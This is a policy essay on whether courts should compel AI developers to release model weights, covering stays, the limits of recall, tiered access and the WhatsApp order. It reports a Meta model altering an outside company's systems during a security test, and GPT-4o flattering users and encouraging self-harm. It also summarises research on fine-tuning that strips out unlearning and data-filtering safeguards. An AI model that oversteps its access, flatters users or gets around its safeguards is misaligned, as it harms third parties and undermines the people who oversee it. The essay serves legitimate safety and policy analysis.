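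Anthropic's June 2026 system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, was less comforting. It concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A mandated release of the weights would in effect provide the model without safeguards. Researchers are trying to build protections that survive release, but a court cannot yet assume that these protections work.

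OpenAI tested for this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance hacking much.

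A statute should require a test of this kind before any mandated release, because it compares the model attackers could have after some work with what they already have. OpenAI's reassuring result would not carry over to a mandated release, because OpenAI chose to publish a model weaker than its best, whereas rivals would ask a court for one of the strongest. OpenAI also ran the study itself. In a contested case, an independent evaluator would need the weights, a large computing budget and the expertise to imitate a capable attacker, and the result would still be only a lower bound on what attackers might achieve.

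### What a delay buys

A legislator who wants rivals to benefit but fears misuse might require developers to share a model some time after its launch. Moonshot chose a very short delay for its Kimi K3 model, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish the weights by 27 July.

Let g be the number of months after launch at which an open model would have matched the closed one without a mandate, and d the number of months after launch at which the mandate takes effect. The extra exposure, meaning the time for which the public has the capability earlier than it otherwise would, is

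extra exposure = max(0, g − d).

With g = 6, immediate release adds six months of exposure and a three-month delay adds three. A 12-month delay adds none, but by then rivals have had an equally good free model for six months. The formula also measures roughly how long the released model stays ahead of the free ones, and therefore how much it benefits rivals, so a delay that reduces the danger also reduces the benefit.

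The timing of a release can separate its benefit from its danger only if g, the lag of free models, differs between ordinary and hazardous skills. CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 suggest a lag of about six months in general ability and four in hacking. If those figures held for the next model, a release after four months would give rivals a two-month lead over free models without adding cyber exposure. Epoch AI instead estimates a lag of four months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. In that case, a release late enough to add no cyber exposure would come two or three months after free models had caught up in ordinary work. Until testers agree on which lag is longer, nobody can design a delay that relies on the difference.

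Uncertainty about g is itself a reason for a longer delay. Suppose open models are equally likely to catch up in four months or in eight, and the mandated release is delayed by six. The release then adds two months of exposure if they take eight months and none if they take four, since exposure cannot fall below zero. The average is one extra month, even though the formula gives zero when g is set to its average of six months.

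The formula also gives every month equal weight. For software flaws, the early months are probably more dangerous, because defenders have had less time to find and repair them with the closed model, which is why AISI calls the lag a preparation time. Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months and that danger is proportional to the flaws that remain. With g = 6, the second three months are half as dangerous as the first three, so a three-month delay would remove two thirds of the added danger, although it removes only half of the months. A hospital that never installs the repairs would not get this extra reduction.

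Months of exposure do not measure severity either, because the capability gap they represent depends on how fast models are improving. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If the doubling time is T months, a lead of g months corresponds to tasks 2^(g/T) times as long. A six-month lead means tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long.

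Even that calculation leaves out thresholds. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can handle may make no practical difference until the model can complete an entire attack without an expert. Many more people can then attempt one. One month's early access to a model above that threshold could therefore do much more harm than six months' early access to a model below it. In biology, a single successful attack could cause more harm than thousands of computer break-ins. Legislators should therefore combine any delay with a test for hazardous skills, and a model found to have them should not become eligible for release merely because the delay has ended.

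A mandate would also change g. If the law made a leading developer publish every model three months after launch, open models that had trailed that developer by six months would now trail by at most three. The public would get hazardous capabilities three months earlier with each new generation. Open-weight developers could then train their next models from the published weights, which might reduce the lag further. The compelled developer might also spend less on new models, which would slow progress at the frontier and reduce both the danger and the benefit.

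A court could therefore underestimate the danger if it compared each release with open models that earlier orders had already improved. By the third or fourth order, every release would look like a small addition. The fairer comparison is with the open models that would probably have existed without any court orders, but that estimate becomes more speculative with every release. NTIA's *Recommendations* urged the government to track how long capabilities take to get from closed models to open ones, and to set thresholds for action in advance. An authority would need to start those records before the first mandated release, because the mandate would affect the lag afterward.

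## Weight release cannot be undone, while antitrust remedies can be revised

An authority that underestimates the marginal risk of a release can try to correct its mistake with several tools from competition law. But lawyers designed these tools for duties that a later order can change, such as supplying a rival or ending a contract. They work much less well on model weights that strangers have already copied.

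### How courts and authorities correct a remedy

**A stay** suspends an order while a higher court reviews it. American appeal courts consider the appeal's likelihood of success, irreparable harm and the balance between the parties' interests, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). They also consider the public interest.

In the US case against Google's search monopoly, for example, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and ads. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend those duties, arguing that the appeal judges should rule before it shared users' private queries, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports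 that Mehta refused on 7 May because Google could not prove irreparable harm while the licence terms, privacy safeguards and recipients were still unknown. Google may try again once a competitor is set to receive access, according to Perlman (2026), in *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*.

Appeal courts sometimes suspend an injunction after the trial judge has refused to. The Ninth Circuit did this in August 2025 in Epic Games' case about Google's app store. The court later gave Google ten months instead of eight to carry out the injunction's main duties, according to an order published by FindLaw.

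**Interim measures** impose a duty before the final decision. The European Commission can order them if it finds a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Italy's order about WhatsApp is a national example. In 2001, the Commission used interim measures to order IMS Health, a data company, to let its rivals license the map of 1,860 German sales areas on which it based its pharmaceutical reports. The president of the EU's lower court suspended the order within months, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003. But in 2004, the president of the same court refused to suspend Microsoft's duty to disclose secret technical information, because Microsoft had not proved that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable damage. A developer ordered to hand over its weights could not be sure that the court would suspend the order.

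Courts can modify an order that no longer fits the facts. An American court can relax a decree if the defendant shows that the facts or law have changed significantly and proposes a modification suited to that change. The government can also ask for a stricter decree. In *United Shoe* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a trial court could tighten a decree that had failed to restore competition after ten years.

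Expiry dates and review clauses limit how long a mistake can last. Mehta's ban on exclusive distribution contracts, for example, runs for six years. The 2002 decree against Microsoft was due to last five years, but the court extended parts of it until 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce usable technical documents for its licensees.

### What each tool can still do

| | API access | Weights licensed to named firms | Published weights |
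|---|---|---|---|
| Stay before access begins | Fully effective | Fully effective | Fully effective |
| Suspension or modification afterwards | Stops further use at once | Ends the right to use the weights, but copies may remain | Stops official downloads and future releases |
| Expiry | Ends access | Licensees must delete their copies, which is hard to check | Ends the duty to publish new versions |

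*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Cutting off an API prevents further misuse through it, but does not erase a model that a customer has already distilled or repair a network that an attacker has already entered.

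A licence for named firms can be only partly undone. The court can revoke it, order the licensees to delete their copies and punish any who refuse. Honest firms will comply, but a thief or a disloyal employee may already have a copy. In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Legal terms are weaker still against people the court cannot reach. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people used Meta's later models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

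A stay works equally well for all three forms of access, but only if someone requests it in time. The court first considers irreparable harm to the applicant, which for a developer means lost sales and secrets. It considers the danger to everyone else as part of the public interest, but a developer that has settled the case or expects to profit from the release has no reason to raise that danger.

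### Whether governments can recall a published model

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that a ban on published weights would still be useful. People usually get such a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all four companies. He compares the ban with gun control and laws against child pornography, which governments enforce even though some criminals escape. A banned model would move to the dark web, where few ordinary users would look for it. He concedes that hosts and users outside US jurisdiction are the real gap, and hopes that cooperation with China can narrow it.

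He is right that recall is a matter of degree. A teenager who wants to try a hacking tool may give up if the first search results no longer lead to it. Platforms can also look for renamed copies, because researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights alone which model it was derived from. But Casper and colleagues add that platforms hosting many models already struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules.

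The ban is much weaker against offshore hosts and private copies. A host abroad can continue to offer the file, and people can pass it directly between their computers. Cloud companies can remove a model from their own menus, but they usually cannot see which model a customer has loaded onto rented chips. Suppose people download a model three million times in the month before a recall, and 99.9% of the copies then disappear. That rate is invented and very optimistic, yet 3,000 copies would remain, and people could make more from each. This would still be a great improvement if the model helps with petty fraud, but if it helps with a pathogen, the remaining copies might be enough to cause serious harm.

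A recall would also end nearly all of the mandate's benefit to competition but only part of the danger. The rivals that the mandate was meant to help are registered companies with customers and lawyers, so they would stop using the model at once, while criminals would keep using it.

The cooperation with China that MacCarthy proposes would help most if both governments acted before publication, while only the developer has the weights. His article mainly argues for reviewing open models before release, and that argument doesn't depend on how well a recall works.

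### Safeguards meant to survive release

If nobody can reliably recall a model, a developer might try to publish one that never learned the dangerous material. Training a finished model to refuse requests doesn't achieve this, because the knowledge remains in the weights. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, hasn't achieved it so far either. According to Casper and colleagues, independent researchers undid the best unlearning methods with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjusting the weights.

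O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing documents related to biological threats before training. They used a list of suspect terms to flag the documents, and in one version a small model rechecked some of those flagged. The stricter version dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch and tested them on biology that is related to such threats but not itself hazardous. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on these questions but about as well on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models protected after training.

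The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could read the material directly, so the model might add little. This argument is more persuasive for a simple fact than for a long project in which the difficulty is applying what one has read. Adding a second safeguard helped with this weakness, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

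Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on one advanced chip and costs roughly $50, which makes the 10,000 steps look less impressive. The attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which may be the larger obstacle.

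Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to three billion weights. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed on others, and the difference grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing even for the largest model. They conclude that filtering works moderately well until someone with the relevant data decides to reverse it.

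In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and also periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting some of the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At about one billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This twentyfold advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may be greater in larger ones. Still, two million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and nobody has published a test of the method on a model of commercial size.

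*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the earlier findings on filtering and unlearning, and warns that some models might enable serious misuse even if developers release them with safeguards. Hacking is probably the hardest subject to filter out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap among the open questions.

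These methods also have to begin before or during pretraining, so a developer cannot add them to an existing model when a court orders its release. The developer would have to train a second model, perhaps at nearly the cost of the first. A statute that announced its requirements in advance could avoid some of this expense. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates a dangerous ability in a small group of weights, which the developer can remove after training. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the full one for trusted users.

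Other methods are meant to let a developer revoke access after delivery. The developer might release most of a model but run the rest on its own server, or make the model run only on special secure chips. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the part the developer keeps, that traffic between the two parts slows every answer, and that the chips would suit only a few uses.

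### An illustrative two-year choice

Suppose a court can either release a model's weights now, or open the API for a year and then release the weights if no serious hazard has appeared. All the numbers here are invented. Releasing the weights brings the public a benefit of 10 a year through competition, and API access brings 6. There is a 10% chance that someone discovers a serious hazard after the first year. The hazard then causes harm H if the weights have been released, and none otherwise.

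Releasing at once gives two years of benefit minus the expected harm:

10 + 10 − 0.1H = 20 − 0.1H.

Starting with the API gives 6 in the first year. In the second year there is a 90% chance of releasing the weights and gaining 10, and a 10% chance of closing all access and gaining nothing:

6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.

Immediate release is better only if 20 − 0.1H is more than 15, so H must be below 50, which is five years' worth of the benefit from weights. Waiting reduces the benefit by 4 in the first year and by an average of 1 in the second, but it leaves the court able to decide later whether to release the weights.

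More generally, let w be the yearly benefit of weights, a the yearly benefit of API access and p the chance of a hazard. Immediate release wins if

H < (w − a)/p + w.

If the API serves rivals better, w − a is smaller and the case for waiting is stronger. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Immediate release wins if H is below |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
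| API access continues safely after a hazard appears | 44 |
| The chance of a hazard is 1% | 410 |
| The API year reveals only half of the hazards | 90 |
| A recall prevents half of the harm but ends rivals' use | 80 |
| Waiting does lasting damage to competition worth 2 | 70 |

In the fourth row, poor detection favours release because waiting has little value if the court learns little from it. It would be better to improve the testing, or not to release the weights at all if H could be very large. With H at 1,000, immediate release is the better choice only if the chance of a hazard is below about 0.4%, and few evaluators could support so precise an estimate.

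The example also assumes that no open-weight developer catches up during the two years.

### Harm to competition that cannot be undone

The table's last row represents an argument that enforcers are making against Google. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* warns that if the courts suspend the remedies during a two- or three-year appeal, Google may lock up AI distribution as thoroughly as it did search distribution. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes a group of states as saying that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

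Delay can do permanent damage. A start-up that runs out of money during an appeal will not reopen even if it wins, and its engineers may by then be working for the defendant. Customers also form habits, and the leading product collects data that improves it further. In the example, each unit of lasting damage from waiting raises the threshold for H by 10, so 10 units would raise it from 50 to 150.

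The damage from delay depends on what access rivals have in the meantime. A coding start-up with good API access would lose little, because it can keep growing while the court waits. A laboratory that needs weights to train its own model might lose a generation of research. In the search case, the feared damage comes from default placements and exclusive deals, which a court could stop without releasing any weights. The risk of damage from delay is therefore a good reason to impose reversible remedies quickly, but a weaker reason to hurry an irreversible one.

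Losing a competitor harms customers through higher prices and poorer products, but new firms may enter later, as AI developers have begun to do in search. A successful attack with a pathogen could harm people who never used either company's product. An authority should count both harms, but it should not assume they are similar in size just because both are irreversible.

### Drafting consequences

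A court should not order weights to leave the developer's control until all appeals have ended. If an appeals court reverses an order for API access, rivals lose that access, but reversing an order to publish weights does not restore the developer's control over them. The order should include this delay so that it does not depend on a party asking for a stay.

The delay can be long. Plaintiffs sued Google over search in October 2020, and Mehta issued his remedies almost five years later. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Washington takes about a year to decide after a notice of appeal. *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that both sides were still asking in October 2026 for a hearing as soon as 9 December, 15 months after the remedies order. A model named in such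 an order would be obsolete before anyone received it.

An order could deal with this by requiring the developer to give rivals API access immediately, to current and later versions, and leaving the decision about weights until the appeals are over. The court would then consider a model that still has some value to rivals. The developer would also gain less from prolonging its appeal, because it would have to provide API access throughout.

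The US government has considered staged release before. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists it among possible restrictions, along with official approval of licences before developers release weights. Anthony Barrett, a commenter, wanted developers to withhold weights until a period of controlled access had passed without substantial harm. In a mandate, the same steps would limit what a court may compel.

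A hazard review should come before each stage. A year without incidents on the API is not enough to pass it, because the filters may have blocked requests that would succeed once someone had the weights. Reviewers should examine the blocked requests as well as the successful ones, and run the kind of hostile fine-tuning test that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

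The API stage also has to last long enough for problems to be found. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, it disclosed that the model had altered an outside company's systems during a security test that the testing contractor had misconfigured and left connected to the internet. MacCarthy uses this incident to argue that Meta should test the next version just as strictly before publishing its weights. If a court had ordered the weights released on launch day, the public would have had them for 27 days before learning of the incident.

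The order should also specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. A rival would gain from obstructing them if the next stage began automatically, and the developer would gain if it could be delayed indefinitely. The court could leave API access in place, require the reviewers to explain the delay, and appoint new reviewers if the developer had withheld information. It could also let the developer suspend the API immediately in an emergency, subject to a hearing within days, since a formal motion to modify the order might take months. The power to compel the release of weights should expire on a set date, so that the court cannot use an old monopoly finding to force the release of a much more capable model many years later.

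## Remedies that help rivals without spreading model capabilities

A court needs no hazard review if the rival can compete without the defendant's model. Many excluded firms already have a good model but lack something else, such as a way to reach users or enough chips. In June 2026, for example, the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp.

### The WhatsApp order

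Meta runs an interface that lets businesses exchange automated messages with WhatsApp users. It opened the interface to companies of all sizes in May 2022, and AI developers began using it to offer chatbots inside the app. Luzia, a small assistant, arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026). From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the chatbots' replies.

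On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how Italy and Brazil obtained exemptions for their own users. Dataconomy reported that Meta readmitted the assistants across Europe in March for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country.

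If a user receives ten replies a day, the chatbot's developer would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 for that user over 30 days, on top of the cost of running the model. Many users pay nothing for a chatbot. The EU's competition commissioner, Ribera, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that rivals could not sustain such a fee. Meta then offered a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

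The Commission imposed its order on 9 June. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains how the facts met both conditions for interim measures, an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023, and to have abused that position by closing an interface it had built for other companies and already opened to them. The Commission considered the later fee equivalent to a ban.

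The risk was urgent because small firms could still challenge large ones in the young market for assistants. Mondaq says that an assistant which gains users and data early may keep an advantage that no later decision can remove. A normal investigation would probably have come too late, as Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission which found that investigations took almost four years on average.

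Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. The duty lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta did not comply, it could face fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Ribera emphasised that Meta did not have to build anything new. Poke, another small assistant, announced its return within two days (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). ChatGPT came back on 13 July.

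### Why the order spreads no model

When someone in Europe writes to ChatGPT on WhatsApp, Meta's interface carries the message to OpenAI, which runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answer. Neither company receives any part of the other's models, and OpenAI can log, filter or refuse any request. If the Commission had instead ordered Meta to license the weights of Muse Spark, Luzia would have gained a model it had not asked for and still could not have reached WhatsApp's users.

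The order does make existing models slightly easier to reach. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* notes that people can use ChatGPT on WhatsApp without an OpenAI account, so someone OpenAI has banned might return with a new phone number. But OpenAI controls what the WhatsApp version can do, and it can limit help with hazardous tasks to users it has identified.

### Meta's objections and the appeal

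The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their traffic strained its systems and that the fee had restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

The argument that rivals need access to WhatsApp is stronger for some than for others. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, and it claimed about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If the two figures are comparable, about 6% of ChatGPT's users used it through WhatsApp. Losing WhatsApp probably mattered more to Luzia, which had launched there.

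Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The complaint was only partly right in June, because Meta seems not to have charged any business for ordinary replies then. According to its *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), Meta resumed charging all businesses for them on 1 October 2026, so European shops must now pay to answer customers, while the order entitles OpenAI to do so free.

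Schrepel points out that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an Article 102 order, and that its decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. Returning to the old price was practical because nobody had to calculate a new one, but three years is a long time to keep the old price once other customers have to pay.

Charging everyone the same price per message would not solve the problem. At €0.05 per message, a shop that sends a customer three replies a month pays €0.15, while a chatbot that sends 300 pays €15. Poke said it would accept reasonable charges and preferred a fee per user. A modest per-user fee would address most of Meta's complaint without driving the chatbots out again.

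Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order. Meta can dispute whether the order was urgent, and the Commission will have to prove the abuse in full in the main case. The result will probably depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rivals, according to Mondaq.

The Commission may not have to prove that much. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Commission's new guidelines treat restrictions on an API built for outsiders as potentially abusive even if rivals could manage without access. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that the guidelines go beyond settled case law in places, but the Android Auto judgment supports the Commission on this point.

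### Exclusive contracts and tying

According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority opened its case against Meta in July 2025 over a different complaint, that Meta had pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp. This resembles tying, in which a seller makes customers of one product take another as well. An exclusive contract has a similar effect if, for example, a phone maker promises to install only one company's assistant.

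A ban on such practices helps only rivals whose products people would choose if they could easily find them. Even then, users who tend to keep the default may not switch.

A rival whose assistant runs on someone else's operating system may also need technical access to that system. In July 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to specify which Android features Google must open to competing assistants. The features include voice activation and permission to act in other apps, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has appealed against both decisions and asked for interim relief.

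These measures also carry risks. A criminal who takes control of an assistant could use its permissions to read messages or make payments, and search data can reveal private matters even after anonymisation. Google therefore needs to be able to run security checks. But the measures don't require Google to share Gemini or the assistant's developer to share its own model.

### Data portability and switching rights

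Some customers stay with a worse assistant because they would lose months of saved conversations and instructions by leaving. A right to transfer this material to a competitor removes that obstacle. A business could also take its prompts, test questions and fine-tuning examples. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, bans charges for switching between cloud providers from 12 January 2027. These rights do not help a rival that cannot reach customers.

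Portability can also spread some capability, because saved conversations contain the model's answers. If 100,000 users each transferred 500 conversations, the new provider would have 50 million conversations it could use for distillation. A statute could let the provider use a person's history to serve that person, but not to train a general model.

### Equal access to cloud computing and chips

A cloud company that develops its own models can give them the best chips and the lowest prices. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes Gail Slater, who has since left the Justice Department, raising this concern. A duty to treat outside developers equally would stop the favouritism but would not increase the supply of chips.

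Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, its own laboratory wants 80,000, and outside developers want 70,000. If the laboratory takes all it wants, the outside developers get 20,000. If a rule gives everyone two thirds of their request, the outside developers get about 46,700. That rule would encourage everyone to request more than they need, so the company would have to require deposits or look at past use.

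Competition authorities have similar concerns about Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that American officials asked whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers who bought only from it. According to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, they have also explored whether it offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a start-up. Banning such offers would help competing chip makers directly, and would help AI developers later if competition lowered prices.

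### Separating models from applications

Equal treatment does not stop a margin squeeze, but separating the model business from the products built on it removes the motive for one. A company that sold models but no coding tool would have no reason to squeeze independent toolmakers.

Separation can mean separate accounts, separate management or the sale of one business. The 1984 break-up of the Bell System took the last and strongest form, putting local telephone networks and long-distance service under different owners. If an AI developer sold its coding tool, the new owner would use the developer's models through the API like any other customer, and the developer would keep the weights.

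Separation would make it harder for developers to learn from applications. When one company makes both a model and a coding tool, its engineers can see where the tool fails and train the next model to do better. Separation also leaves the model company free to charge a monopoly price or sign an exclusive contract with one toolmaker, unless the order forbids it.

### Public computing capacity

Governments can also pay for chips and lend them to universities and start-ups. Suppose a leading developer uses 100,000 chips for three months to train a model, and a public centre has 10,000. The centre would need 30 months for the same work and could serve nobody else in that time. It could instead support 100 smaller projects at once, with 100 chips each. A centre this size would help people adapt and study models, or train small ones for particular uses, but it would not produce a new competitor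 to OpenAI. The operator can also check who applies and stop a dangerous project.

### Merger control and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By October, the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a crucial distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia might, for instance, promote models that run best on its own chips or neglect the software that competing chips need. Ten civil society groups told European authorities that the deal could replace dependence on a few model developers with dependence on one chip maker.

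Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will remain open to the whole industry and will not require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. He resigned in November and returned to the job later that month. If he leaves again, his promise may not hold.

An authority can make such promises enforceable. In October 2026, the FTC proposed letting the advertising group Publicis buy LiveRamp, whose data-connection services much of the industry uses, subject to conditions on Publicis's conduct. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) explains that the agency believed Publicis would have the ability and incentive to shut out competitors. A similar order for Hugging Face could require it to treat chip makers and cloud companies equally. The order should not require the site to host every model, because removing a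 dangerous model from Hugging Face is one of the few ways to slow its spread.

Nvidia's Hugging Face deal was still pending at the beginning of December 2026, and the Justice Department had not sued to stop it. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. The European Commission may lack the power to review the deal. Bologa explains that at least two of the merging firms must normally have EU turnover above €250 million each, while Hugging Face's annual revenue is $150 million. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that also fell below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged that review in court. A ruling was due in December. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal.

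Blocking the purchase or attaching conditions to it would not spread capabilities, because the models that Hugging Face offers for download are already public. However, merger control does not help against a firm that became dominant without buying other companies.

### Whether these remedies spread capability anyway

Cheaper chips and fairer cloud contracts would let more firms train powerful models, some of which would have hazardous capabilities. Access to WhatsApp could have the same effect more slowly, because revenue from users pays for training. Even so, a newcomer that trains its own model can keep the weights on its own servers and monitor its customers.

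The risk of theft still grows with the number of developers. If each developer of a hazardous model has a 3% chance per year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, with four developers and about 22% with eight. An order to publish, by comparison, would be certain to make the weights available to everyone.

A newcomer that publishes its own weights is a bigger problem than theft. Challengers often publish weights to attract users, which makes the model public just as a court-ordered release would, only later. Governments can use the extra time to require tests before publication. They can also attach safety conditions to the computing power they provide, and cloud companies can check who rents large numbers of chips. An authority worried about this kind of spread should therefore try remedies that give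 rivals access to distribution before remedies that give them computing power.

### Where the model is the bottleneck

Windsurf had customers and a working product when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. It needed the model, so distribution through WhatsApp or a right to move data between clouds would not have helped. Public computing might eventually allow someone to train a substitute, but a start-up with a few months of funding cannot wait for that.

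To check whether access to users is the obstacle, an authority can ask whether a rival with an equally good model could compete. On WhatsApp it could not, because Meta kept out even ChatGPT. If such a rival could compete, the obstacle is the model itself, and the authority should consider API access on equal terms before any remedy that transfers model weights.

There is still little evidence on how well the weaker remedies work. The WhatsApp order brought assistants back within weeks, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many users returned or whether Meta AI lost any. The table pairs each exclusion with the remedy that could fix it while spreading the least capability, and lists what it would leave unsolved.

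| Exclusion | Least diffusing remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A platform bans rival assistants or prices them out | Access to the platform's interface at a workable price | The rival still needs a good assistant |
| Exclusive contracts or pre-installation keep rivals from users | Ban on exclusivity and tying, with access to device features where necessary | Users may keep the default |
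| Customers cannot take their data with them | Portability and switching rights | Rivals may distill a model from transferred answers |
| A cloud or chip supplier favours its own models or loyal customers | Equal terms of supply | Chips stay scarce, and more firms may train hazardous models |
| A developer squeezes independent toolmakers' margins | Separation of models from applications | The model may still be overpriced |
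| Researchers and small firms cannot afford computing | Public computing capacity | Too small for the largest models |
| A powerful firm buys a platform that its rivals need | Blocking the merger, or enforceable conditions | No effect on firms that grow without mergers |
| No adequate substitute for the model exists | API access on equal terms | Customers may misuse or distill the model |

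## Tiered access as a middle path

A developer that must serve everyone on equal terms will serve some people who mean harm. Tiered access can reduce that danger by giving users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are and what they need. A shop and a bank's security team might use the same model, but only the security team would get help attacking a network to test its defences.

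### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind such arrangements. People can use a model without having a copy of its file. Shevlane argues that sharing part of the file doesn't work, because users end up either unable to use the model or able to use it without restriction. Microsoft researchers, for example, once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users got no replies unless they found substitute code online, in which case they got all of them. A developer that keeps the file and lets people use the model can control that use much more precisely, and can change the limits later.

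Shevlane divides the developer's controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what and how much. They can be technical, such as a filter on answers, or procedural, such as vetting customers. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could delete medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want diagnoses and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

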